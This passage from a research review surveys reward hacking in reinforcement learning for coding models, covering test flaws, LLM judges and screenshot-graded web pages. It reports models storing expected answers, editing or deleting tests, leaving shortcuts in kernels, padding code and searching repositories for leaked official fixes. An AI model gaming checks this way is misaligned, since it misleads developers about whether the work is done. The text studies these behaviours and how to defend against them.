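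Baronio and colleagues had a much worse result when they first trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to write correct kernels. The model learned to use the reference implementation it was supposed to replace, which gives the right answer without a new kernel. These outputs were probably the only ones in their groups to earn a reward, so training reinforced them strongly, as it did the empty answers on hard problems in Lyu and colleagues' runs. The result probably differed from Zhang's partly because this trick works on every kernel task, whereas Zhang's false positives were ordinary bugs specific to individual tasks, from which a model could learn no general habit.

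Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger starting model and added rules that gave zero reward to forbidden shortcuts. The stronger model still used a partial shortcut, rewriting the simple operations and leaving the computationally heavy ones unchanged, until the researchers made the rules stricter. The rules search the program's text for specific forbidden operations, so adding comments can't satisfy them.

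A developer can identify many of the tasks with weak tests before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Like Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure, this share counts errors that the policy actually makes. It predicted where false positives would occur in training (rank correlation 0.80). On the tasks it flagged, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the others. Because false positives were so concentrated, repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of them.

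Zhang's experiments used small models, short tasks and brief training runs, so larger models may well learn to exploit weak tests more. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, a policy rewarded for passing the two simplest tests learned to write incorrect programs that people found hard to recognize as wrong.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

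In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. One suite imported a function by a name that the task never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. A task from the SymPy library described one bug, but its tests also covered two others that the original developers had fixed at the same time. These flaws remained even though three engineers had checked every problem before OpenAI first published the set in 2024.

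A policy can pass tests that require details missing from the task description if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention. If a task like this appeared in training, honest fixes would fail and a remembered one might be the only output in its group to earn a reward. The audit covered a benchmark, but developers build training tasks from public repositories in much the same way, so those tasks probably have similar flaws.

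Overly strict tests may also encourage cheating. Gabor and colleagues gave 154 hard competition problems to three commercial coding agents, which could read and edit most of the tests. For nine of the problems, the tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. One problem asked for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but its tests accepted only one arbitrary pair. The table shows how many solutions contained stored answers.

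| Agent | 145 sound problems | 9 flawed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0 | 2 |

Nine problems are very few, and storing the expected answer is arguably reasonable when no honest program can pass. But a policy that earns rewards this way in training may learn to do it elsewhere. One remedy is to run several different correct solutions against the tests before training starts. Tests that reject any of them are too strict. If no second solution exists, someone has to compare the tests with the task description.

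### Stored answers and held-out tests

The usual defence against stored answers is to hide some tests from the agent. Gabor and colleagues hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were reward hacks, and three were partial methods, such as a program that solves small cases properly and prints 0 for large ones. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three more of Claude Code's partial methods passed every test, including the hidden ones.

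When used to detect cheating, held-out tests also flagged ordinary bugs and missed some of the partial methods of cheating. They added little to an LLM judge that read each program and decided whether it was an honest attempt. On the sound problems, GPT-5 as the judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating. The evidence is thin, since the set used to compare judges had only 12 confirmed hacks, and people only spot-checked the solutions that no method had flagged.

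This result is compatible with judges performing poorly on correctness. A reader can recognize the stored answers in program D at a glance, but has to work out what the code does to find the bug in program A. The agents also hadn't trained against the judge, so they had no practice in hiding what they did.

Zhang's study includes a harder test, in which judges read programs that had passed the weak tests and rated how likely each was to be correct. A judge's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. On the small models' programs, GPT-5.6 scored 96% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%. Simply rating shorter programs higher scored 63% to 67%, because the wrong programs tended to be a little longer. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 62% on programs it had written itself. The two sets of programs differ in other ways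 too, but the results suggest that a judge helps most when it is much stronger than the model that wrote the code. If the judge's rating becomes part of the reward, models may again be rewarded for padding their code.

Held-out tests can't be used to tell cheating from bugs, but this doesn't matter for a reward, because a program that fails a valid test is wrong either way and shouldn't earn full credit. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, no program with stored answers passed the hidden tests on a sound problem. Hiding the tests that set the reward is therefore an easy and fairly strong defence.

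Hidden tests can become less effective over time, because every score gives the policy some information about them. Baronio and colleagues avoided this by comparing each kernel with the reference implementation on random inputs. D's stored answers would fail such a check. Developers who can't generate fresh inputs need a separate set of tests that never affects the reward to detect when the policy has overfit to the others.

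### When the parts work and the whole doesn't

Held-out tests reveal more as programs get larger. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents to build 30 complete systems, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agents could see an average of 59 tests per task, each of which checked one feature. An average of 93 hidden tests combined the same features, as real users would. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group the rows of one, and a hidden test might do both in a single query. The measure is

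$$\text{gap} = \text{share of visible tests passed} - \text{share of hidden tests passed}$$

Every model scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but the gap was often large. Its 90th percentile, which the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, or about 50 points across the whole range of tasks. The trend is loose (R² = 0.21) because some small tasks were difficult and some large ones were easy to divide into parts. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

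Size here means the length of the reference solution, so the result concerns larger tasks, not padded programs. The most blatant hack was shorter than the honest attempt it replaced. An agent asked for a C compiler wrote a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table of stored results that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so the table replaced the compiler.

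Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and never built the shared structure that would let the features work together. One database passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call any gap between the two results reward hacking, which is a broad use of the term. Some of the gap must exist because combining features is harder, especially as weaker models had larger gaps. Either way, a developer who relied on the visible tests would overestimate how well the code works.

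Showing the agents more demanding tests helped only sometimes. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9. For the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and for several other tasks it hardly changed. The extra tests seem to help when an agent could build the right structure but had no reason to, not when it lacks the ability. Zhao and colleagues didn't train any models, so the experiment shows what happens when agents repeatedly revise their work to pass tests. Training on the same tests would encourage the same behavior.

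### Changing the tests

A policy that can write to the test files can change the tests, which is easier than solving the task. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied this with a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the tests. The reward depended on whether the tests passed. A separate check, which never affected training, recorded whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

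Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then tried fine-tuning the models first, on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the tests, but 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After reinforcement learning, two previously honest models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheated on more than 96% of puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

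The remedy is an isolated grader, a separate environment that runs the policy's submitted program against a clean copy of the tests that the policy has never been able to modify. The grader should also compare the results with the expected ones outside the process that runs the program, so that the program can't interfere with the comparison. Khalifa and colleagues' separate check applied the same principle by using the original numbers and target. Developers should also use this kind of check to filter fine-tuning examples, because the editable tests let the cheating through.

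Isolating the test files works better than watching for edits to them, because edits can be hard to interpret. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, Gemini CLI deleted the test files on five problems, but only after its programs had passed, apparently to tidy up.

### Looking up the answer

An agent that repairs a real repository may be able to find the official fix. Developers usually create these tasks by copying a project and reverting it to its state before the fix, but the copy can still contain later versions of the code. An agent that submits the official fix will pass even excellent tests in an isolated grader, because the program is correct. Training then rewards the agent for searching, when the developers wanted to teach debugging.

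The remedy is to remove the later history and block network access. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested how agents behave after this cleaning. Eight recent models from five Chinese developers, along with Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison, each tried 20 tasks three times. The tasks came from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui counted attempts to reach later versions of the code, to recover deleted data from the project's version history, and to search the rest of the machine for the answer.

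Nearly every model made such attempts, usually after honest work had stalled. In one run, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the copied repository. More models tended to make attempts on harder tasks. The two tasks with no attempts were minor, one involving a malformed email address and the other a missing file-type label. Claude Opus 4.8 was counted as making an attempt on only one task, where looking at installed software was a normal part of the job.

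These counts measure attempts, and the cleaned repositories contained no fix to find. They may also include innocent behaviour, because an engineer could have good reasons to look at installed libraries in other tasks too. Gui believes the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, especially given the reasoning about benchmarks, but the study didn't examine how the models were trained and didn't include OpenAI's models.

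If Gui is right, cleaning the repositories now will prevent the searches from succeeding, but the policy may keep searching. A failed search earns no reward but uses little more than some extra tokens, so a reward based on tests discourages searching almost as weakly as it discourages padding.

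## Judges that see or produce execution results

Padding can mislead a judge that only reads code, and tests check only the inputs they include. Developers have tried to combine the strengths of both by showing the judge the results of a run, letting it run the code itself, or adding its score to the test results.

### Showing the judge what happened

Execution evidence is the output, log, trace or screenshot from a run. For example, a log might show that program B gave 5 for the list [5, 5, 3]. The judge then doesn't have to predict the result, and the log contradicts the comment that B handles duplicates.

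In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured how much such evidence helps. BigCodeArena is a website where people request a program and see two versions run, each written by an unnamed language model. They can try the programs and edit the code before voting for one answer, a tie or "both bad". The researchers built a benchmark, BigCodeReward, from 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two turns in which code had run. A judge reads the requests and both final answers and predicts the vote as A, B or a tie, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Each judge did this once with the code alone and once with logs, screenshots or plots as well.

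| Judge | Code only (%) | With execution evidence (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 | +7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3 | 64.5 | +6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 | +9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 | +5.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7 | 60.0 | +5.3 |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9 | 48.0 | −7.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 | −10.5 |

The evidence helped 13 of the 15 judges, eight by more than five points. Some of this gain may come from the benchmark's design, because the voters had seen the programs run and a judge given screenshots shares that information. The votes also record what people preferred, and people don't always prefer the correct program.

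The two judges that got worse both belong to InternVL3, a family of open models that accept images. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to instability when a model has to combine text and images, and their figures for separate topics support that explanation. On problem-solving tasks, where the output is probably mostly text, the evidence helped both models, and InternVL3-78B rose from 50.7% to 54.5%. On web pages, the evidence hurt accuracy badly, and the same model fell from 60.0% to 42.9%. The screenshots, rather than the logs, probably caused the drop. A developer should compare a judge's accuracy with and without each kind of evidence before relying on it.

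The seven commercial models gained an average of 9 points on problem solving, compared with 15 on diagrams and 5 on web pages, so execution evidence is useful even when a program displays nothing. The paper also describes the problem-solving gains as relatively small, but its figures don't support this, since the gains on web pages were smaller.

The best judge still disagreed with the voters a third of the time. Execution evidence covers only what happened in the run, and these judges saw an initial screenshot and never clicked on anything. Similarly, a log showing only that B returns 2 for [3, 1, 2] would misleadingly seem to confirm B's comment. The judge also still reads the comment, and nobody seems to have repeated Moon and colleagues' edits with execution evidence in the prompt.

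### Paying a judge for proof

A judge that can run the program can choose inputs for itself. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained such a judge, called Arbiter, for competition programming. Arbiter receives a problem and one program, which may be right or wrong. It can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but it has no access to the official tests or to a correct solution. It finishes by submitting three things:

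1. A verdict, which is either "accepted" or a type of failure, such as a wrong answer or an exceeded time limit.
2. A diagnosis, which explains the suspected bug in words.
3. A generator, which is a short program that prints one input on which the judged program should fail.

A good submission for program B would contain the verdict "wrong answer", a diagnosis that the function never removes duplicates, and a generator that prints [5, 5, 3].

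During training, a separate system checks the submission by running the judged program on the official tests to establish the right verdict. It then runs the generator, checks that the input it produces is legal, and compares the program's behaviour on that input with a correct solution's. Arbiter never sees the results, which are used only to set its reward. When the program is wrong, Arbiter can earn the following rewards.

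| What Arbiter achieves | Reward |
|---|---|
| It says that the program is wrong | 0.05 |
| The generator runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 |
| The program fails on the input | 0.75 |
| The verdict names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

These add up to 1.00. When the program is correct, the verdict "accepted" earns the full 1.00. The diagnosis earns nothing because the system cannot check it automatically, but a diagnosis longer than 1,000 tokens reduces the reward by 0.05.

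As with unit tests, padding can't affect the check that awards 0.75, but it could still make it harder for Arbiter to find the input.

Deng and colleagues started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that Lyu and colleagues had also used as a judge. They trained it with GRPO on 20,000 programs, many of which failed only a few official tests. They tested the model before and after training on 2,125 wrong programs from two benchmarks. Without tools, the original model found a counterexample for 16.1% of them. With the sandbox, the original model found one for 40.6% and the trained model for 62.7%.

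The accuracy of its verdicts also rose, from 71.4% with the sandbox alone to 87.4% after training, on 900 programs (a third of them correct) for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. For the harder problems, the published figures imply that the false positive rate fell from about 21% to about 7%.

Arbiter also found bugs that weak test suites had missed. About half of the 2,125 programs had passed an online judge's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them, and Arbiter broke 50.7% of these. It also broke two Olympiad programs that the official tests had accepted. One contained a loop whose running time grew with the square of the size of the largest group of identical entries, so Arbiter put all 200,000 entries in one group and the program ran out of time. The other used 0 to mean "no constraint", although 0 was a legal constraint, and a 14-byte input exposed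 the mistake. The training reward includes an extra 0.10 for overturning an official verdict like this.

A counterexample doesn't prove that the diagnosis is right, since a judge can break a program without understanding why it fails. Deng and colleagues therefore had three competitive programmers check 400 diagnoses, and 83% were correct. Among programs that compiled, counterexamples worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones, so rewarding counterexamples is a reasonable way to encourage good diagnoses. When another model used Arbiter's feedback to repair programs, the diagnosis usually helped more than the counterexample, even though only the counterexample had earned a reward.

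Strong models can find counterexamples without running anything. GPT-5.5, given no tools, found counterexamples for 81.5% of the wrong programs in one try, compared with Arbiter's 62.7%. Its answers still count as proof because the separate system runs the program on them. Arbiter's main advantage is price. Deng and colleagues estimate that the output for one program costs $0.0045 with Arbiter and $0.29 with GPT-5.5. At those prices, grading the more than five million outputs in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would cost about $24,000 with Arbiter and $1.5 million with GPT-5.5, excluding the sandbox.

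### The judge that stopped testing

A judge with access to a sandbox won't necessarily use it. In a separate run, Deng and colleagues rewarded the judge only for saying correctly whether a program was right or wrong. The average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of attempts with no tool calls rose from 45% to more than 70%. The training reward rose, while accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

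The judge had learned a shortcut. Because 85% of the training programs were wrong, a judge could have been right 85% of the time by rejecting every program without testing any. Testing could add little accuracy and risked running out of tokens, in which case the attempt received no reward. This is reward hacking by the grader, and a developer who looked only at the training reward would have missed it.

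An even mix of right and wrong programs would remove this shortcut, but rewarding the verdict alone would still give a lucky guess as much credit as a careful investigation. The reward table therefore gives only 0.05 for a rejection without proof.

Arbiter's outputs also grew during training, even though the reward depended on checks that run code. Without a length penalty, the median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens in 50 steps, and the share of attempts aborted, nearly always for taking too long, rose from 13.6% to 26.6%. The number of turns stayed at nine, so each turn got longer. Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applied only to successful attempts that were long compared with the other best attempts in their group. When they left it on throughout a run, counterexample success fell from 62.3% to 59.1%, so they switched it on and off instead.

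### Why a failed search proves little

Running a program can prove it wrong with one counterexample, but can prove it right only by covering every legal input. In one published transcript, Arbiter compared a program with a slow but simple solution on 100,000 random inputs, timed the program on a very large input, and correctly accepted it. These checks are good evidence, but program A would pass similar ones if the random lists had at least two numbers and rarely repeated the largest one.

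For this reason, Arbiter has to prove that a program is wrong but can only assert that one is right. Because a correct assertion earns the full reward, Arbiter can gain by guessing. Suppose it expects to break half of all wrong programs. A successful counterexample earns 1.00 and a legal but harmless input earns 0.20, so an attempt on a wrong program is worth 0.60 on average. Answering "Accepted" then has the higher expected reward whenever the program has more than about a 40% chance of being correct. This threshold is lower if bugs are harder to find, so the reward encourages Arbiter to accept doubtful programs with well-hidden bugs.

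Deng and colleagues tried a penalty of 0.5 whenever the judge accepted a wrong program. On the harder Olympiad problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that the judge accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out of the final version, partly because a judge that chooses among finished programs shouldn't reject good ones. A developer who wanted to use the judge as a training reward might keep the penalty, since reward hacking depends on the judge accepting wrong programs.

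So far, Arbiter has been tested on choosing and repairing programs, and Deng and colleagues didn't train a policy against it. When a 30-billion-parameter model made 64 attempts at each LiveCodeBench problem, a randomly chosen attempt was correct 66.2% of the time and Arbiter's choice 82.6%. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have scored 86.3%. A policy trained against Arbiter might learn to write programs whose bugs Arbiter can't find, much as the policy in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to pass a couple of simple tests.

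### Adding a judge's score to test results

Jain and colleagues combined tests with the model they had trained to read an agent's record and judge its patch. A second trained model writes new tests for each bug after looking at the project's existing ones. For the patches that the reading model ranks highest, the combined score is

$$s = \text{number of new tests passed} + P$$

where P is the reading model's score, between 0 and 1. All other patches drop out, as do those that do worse on the project's existing tests.

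Because P is at most 1, it mainly breaks ties. A patch that passes eight tests with a P of 0.3 scores 8.3, which beats the 7.95 of a patch that passes seven tests with a P of 0.95. Ties are common because, on most problems, fewer than a fifth of the new tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked wrong ones.

With 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, the two methods proved more useful together than apart.

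| Method of choosing a patch | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4 |
| Reading model alone | 42.8 |
| Tests alone | 43.7 |
| Reading model and the project's existing tests | 47.4 |
| Reading model, existing tests and new tests | 51.0 |
| Perfect choice | 64.4 |

Under this rule, an agent's confident summary can't outweigh a single test. It can still do harm earlier, when the reading model chooses which patches the tests will rank. Jain and colleagues found that this preselection helped on balance, since the result fell to 49.8% without it, and they suggest that it limits the damage from bad tests. On a few problems, up to a tenth of the new tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

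Shum and colleagues used a similar combination as a reward in training. If s is the score that SWE-RM gives an attempt without running it, the reward is

$$r = s + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the tests show that the bug is fixed} \\ -0.5 & \text{if the agent didn't finish} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since s lies between 0 and 1, a fix that passes always gets at least as much reward as one that fails. But when every attempt in a group finishes and fails, SWE-RM's score alone determines the update, as a judge's score does when every program passes. This is useful on hard problems, but it also lets the policy increase its reward on them by making a failed attempt look successful.

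This combined reward produced the 3-point gain over tests alone on SWE-bench Verified (54.8% against 51.8%). With SWE-RM alone, scores rose faster at first but levelled off lower than with the combination. Shum and colleagues also tested the trained policies on four other benchmarks. The table gives the percentage solved on each.

| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
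|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| A poorly calibrated judge alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone, which is impressive for a grader that doesn't run any code. The last row shows the risk of using a judge that picks well among finished attempts but gives scores that don't match the real chance of success.

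### The case for grading without running

These results are one reason to take execution-free grading seriously. Another is that most code is hard to run in isolation. *Themis: Training Robust Multilingual Code Reward Models for Flexible Multi-Criteria Scoring* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) points out that test-based training needs self-contained programs, which are rare in real projects. (This Themis is unrelated to the test-writing method of the same name.) Tests also reveal little about security or readability, and running time is a noisy measure unless the developer controls the machine closely.

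Paul and colleagues trained reward models on more than 350,000 pairs of programs in eight languages. In each pair, one program was better on one of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. Many pairs came from developers' changes to public projects, with the newer version treated as better. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, chose the better program in 91.8% of test pairs, compared with 81.2% for the best existing reward model. AceCodeRM-32B, a reward model for code, scored 73.7% on correctness but 49.6% on security, which is no better than guessing.

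Part of this lead may come from similarity between the training and test data, because the researchers collected many of the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs, though from other projects and later dates. A harder test used pairs of correct and incorrect programs edited in ways that mislead judges. The largest model was right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the language, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right 50% to 53% of the time. These models became clearly more robust with size, unlike the judges in Moon and colleagues' experiments.

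In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained judges to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. They ran every program beforehand to find out which was correct, but the judges only read the code. To test for bias, they made misleading edits that were flattering to the wrong programs and unflattering to the correct ones, based partly on Moon and colleagues' work. In another experiment, each wrong program passed 70% to 90% of its tests. The table shows how often the judges picked the correct program. Guessing would be right about 32% of the time.

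| Judge | Ordinary lists (%) | Misleading edits (%) | Nearly correct programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, long reasoning | 49.6 | 41.0 | 40.7 |
| 7 billion, long reasoning | 74.8 | 65.0 | 53.1 |
| 14 billion, brief reasoning | 63.5 | 54.2 | 44.2 |
| 14 billion, long reasoning | 88.0 | 83.7 | 66.8 |

Misleading edits lower the best judge's score by only 4 points, while nearly correct programs lower it by 21. A judge that has learned from execution results can evidently resist much of the misleading presentation that swayed earlier judges, at least when nobody is training a policy against it. Subtle bugs are the bigger weakness, and a program like Program A would get past it.

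SWE-RM and the judges in *Aletheia* grade code without running it, but both needed test results to label their training examples, so someone had to build runnable environments first. Shum and colleagues found that a version of SWE-RM trained on 500 examples was far less well calibrated than one trained on 100,000. Venkatkrishna and colleagues report that scoring takes about 300 milliseconds per program. They didn't train policies with their judges because it would have cost too much, so their results come from fixed lists and don't show whether the judges would stay reliable in training.

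### Judges that read an agent's own record

An agent's record contains execution results, but the agent chose which commands to run. It may have run only the tests it expected to pass, or printed its own success message. A judge that treats the record as evidence has to detect when the agent has cheated.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this with TRACE, a benchmark of 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, with about 26 messages each. The agent behaves honestly in 249 of them, and the other 268 contain one or more of 54 kinds of reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, including the simulated tool use, and three software engineers checked them.

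GPT-5.2 did best of the six models tested, with a detection rate of 45% when it read one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The detection rate is a macro F1 score, not the share of hacks caught. It balances missed hacks against false alarms and gives honest and dishonest conversations equal weight. With TRACE's nearly even split, a coin flip would score about 50%, and a model that called everything honest would score about 33%. Claude Opus 4.5 came closer to calling everything honest when it read conversations singly, as it never flagged an honest agent but missed most of the hacks.

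The models were fairly good at identifying mechanical cheating, such as changes to the tests. This fits Gabor and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 easily recognized stored answers. They were much worse at identifying manipulation of style, which includes adding excessive comments to a program and making it needlessly long. Padding may be hard to detect partly because it is hard to define, since a program with too many comments could just be badly written. When Deshpande and colleagues gave the same model the same conversations again, its answers on style agreed only 70% of the time.

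The models also tended to excuse a hack if the user had accepted the work or the agent had openly admitted the shortcut. As with the failed SymPy fix, what people and agents said about the code influenced the verdict more than it should have.

GRPO already samples outputs in groups, so a judge can easily compare them. But the models in TRACE identified hacks better when 90% of a group was honest than when only 25% was. Comparison would therefore become less useful as an exploit spreads through the policy's outputs.

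## Web pages and other programs graded by what they display

Unit tests work poorly for programs whose purpose is to display something, such as web pages, charts and drawings. A test needs an expected result, but thousands of different pages could satisfy a request for a clinic's website, and people will disagree about which layout looks best. Checking whether a page works requires clicking its buttons, following its links and watching what changes. A script can do this only if whoever writes it knows in advance what the buttons will be called and what each should do.

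Developers often run the program instead, take screenshots and have a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) grade them. If the judge sees only the screenshots, comments and unused functions can't raise the score. But the judge is still grading appearance, now of the screen instead of the source text. A button labelled "Find second largest" is much like program B's comment about duplicates, because it describes what the program should do, and a still picture can't show whether the program does it.

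### From source code to a score

The simplest check is whether the code builds. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) describes a training run that rewarded only a successful build and a clean report from a linter, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in code. About 74% of the apps compiled, but they displayed a blank page. In a typical output, the model wrote a heading and a couple of labelled input boxes, followed by repeated, meaningless words. Adding an LLM judge that read the source code without running it removed the problem, which the build check had missed.

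Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebGen-R1*, went further and opened the pages in a browser. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO to write websites with several pages. The policy fills in a ready-made template, which prevents many basic mistakes, and the grader then works in four stages:

1. A script checks that the output has the required structure, files and commands, and that it follows some rules about their content. A site that fails gets 0.
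2. The grader installs the site's packages and builds it. A site that doesn't build gets 0.
3. A browser opens the site, takes screenshots of its pages and records any error messages.
4. GPT-4o grades the screenshots, and the grader adds two small bonuses.

The reward for a site that reaches the last stage is

$$R = s_{\text{vis}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{err}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{format}}$$

where s_vis is GPT-4o's visual score from 0 to 5, s_err is 1 if the browser and server logged no errors and 0 otherwise, and s_format is 1 if the policy put its reasoning inside the required tags. One visual point is therefore worth ten times as much as an error-free run.

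The prompt instructs GPT-4o to grade the page's appearance, but one of the criteria is whether elements such as search bars are "logically placed and functional". The judge can see a search bar in a screenshot but can only guess whether it works. Jiang and colleagues warn that a visually perfect page can hide broken buttons, but they decided against using an agent to operate the page because it would cost too much and its verdicts would be noisy.

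### A page with dead buttons

Suppose the policy writes two identical-looking web pages for the second-largest-number task. One works, but the other has a dead button, which does nothing and logs no error when clicked. The table compares them with two more pages that both work, one plainer and one that logs a harmless error about a missing icon. The visual scores are illustrative.

| Page | Visual score | No errors | Format | Reward |
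|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, works | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Attractive, dead button | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Plain, works | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Attractive, works, missing icon | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4.1 |

The dead page scores as high as the best working page and higher than the other two. In a group of eight with two attractive dead pages and six plain working ones, GRPO gives each dead page an advantage of +1.62 and each working page −0.54. The error log can't help because the grader never clicks the button, so a page that crashed when clicked would also score 4.2.

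### What the screenshot reward improved

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 600 examples from GPT-4.1 before reinforcement learning, and they also tried each kind of training alone. They tested the trained model on WebGen-Bench, which has 101 website requests and 647 test cases. An agent, also based on GPT-4o, operated each site and checked whether it behaved as requested.

| Training | Sites that render (%) | Functional success (%) |
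|---|---|---|
| None | 30.56 | 1.59 |
| Fine-tuning only | 30.69 | 20.08 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 26.82 | 18.23 |
| Both | 95.89 | 29.21 |

The full training raised valid rendering from 30.56% to 95.89% but functional success only from 1.59% to 29.21%. Fine-tuning alone accounts for about two thirds of the functional gain. Reinforcement learning then tripled the share of sites that rendered and added 9 points of functional success. If both rates cover the same sites, functional success per rendered site fell from about 65% to 30% in this last stage. The sites that began to render may have been harder, which could explain some of the fall.

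The results for different kinds of test also fit a reward that is almost entirely a visual score. The trained model passed 54.9% of the tests of design, such as whether a page used the requested colours, but only 15.9% of the tests of functions. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, had nearly the same overall functional success (30.3%), but it did more evenly on the two kinds, passing 33.3% of the tests of design and 24.7% of the tests of functions.

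The gap between design and function scores alone doesn't prove reward hacking, because working functions are harder for any model to write than a good layout. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison on the same benchmark. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, but it scored only 45.7% on functions, compared with 80.3% on design.

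Jiang and colleagues warn that a badly balanced reward risks reward hacking, but they don't report a case of it. They varied the weights of the two bonuses between 0 and 1 and got the best results with 0.1 for each. When the format bonus was small, a large weight on the absence of errors tended to reduce functional success, possibly because a page can avoid errors by doing less. Functional success rose from 22.4% when the policy made 2 attempts per request to 34.8% when it made 32, so a mostly visual reward can still help a weak model write working sites.

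The visual results need more caution. The trained model scored 3.94 out of 5, above all 15 models it was compared with, including GPT-5 at 3.34. But GPT-4o was the judge in both training and testing, so the score may partly reflect the model learning what GPT-4o rates highly. Three front-end developers also rated 101 sites, and their ratings correlated well with the reward (r = 0.76). This suggests that the reward matches developers' taste, but a judge could achieve that correlation on a fixed set of sites and still miss buttons that don't work.

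### Zero reward for a failed screenshot

ReLook, which Li and colleagues also trained on a visual score, has a stricter rendering rule. The grader takes screenshots when the page loads and one and two seconds later, and if any of them fails, the reward is zero. The three screenshots can reveal an animation that never starts, but the grader doesn't click anything, so a page that doesn't respond to clicks still passes. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, also reads the source code, so comments and padding can also influence the score, limited only by the penalty on very long outputs.

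During training, the share of valid renders rose from about 40% to 80%. On a set of 300 tasks scored out of 100, the visual reward alone raised Qwen2.5-7B from 21.6 to 24.9, and adding the zero-reward rule raised it to 25.8. Li and colleagues say that the rule prevents reward hacking. It improved the score in their comparison, but they didn't count how often the policy exploited the judge without the rule.

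These scores came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in training, so they are better evidence than WebGen-R1's visual scores. Five human annotators also ran the outputs of the original and fully trained models on 100 tasks. They preferred the trained model's output on 50 tasks, the original's on 20 and neither on 30.

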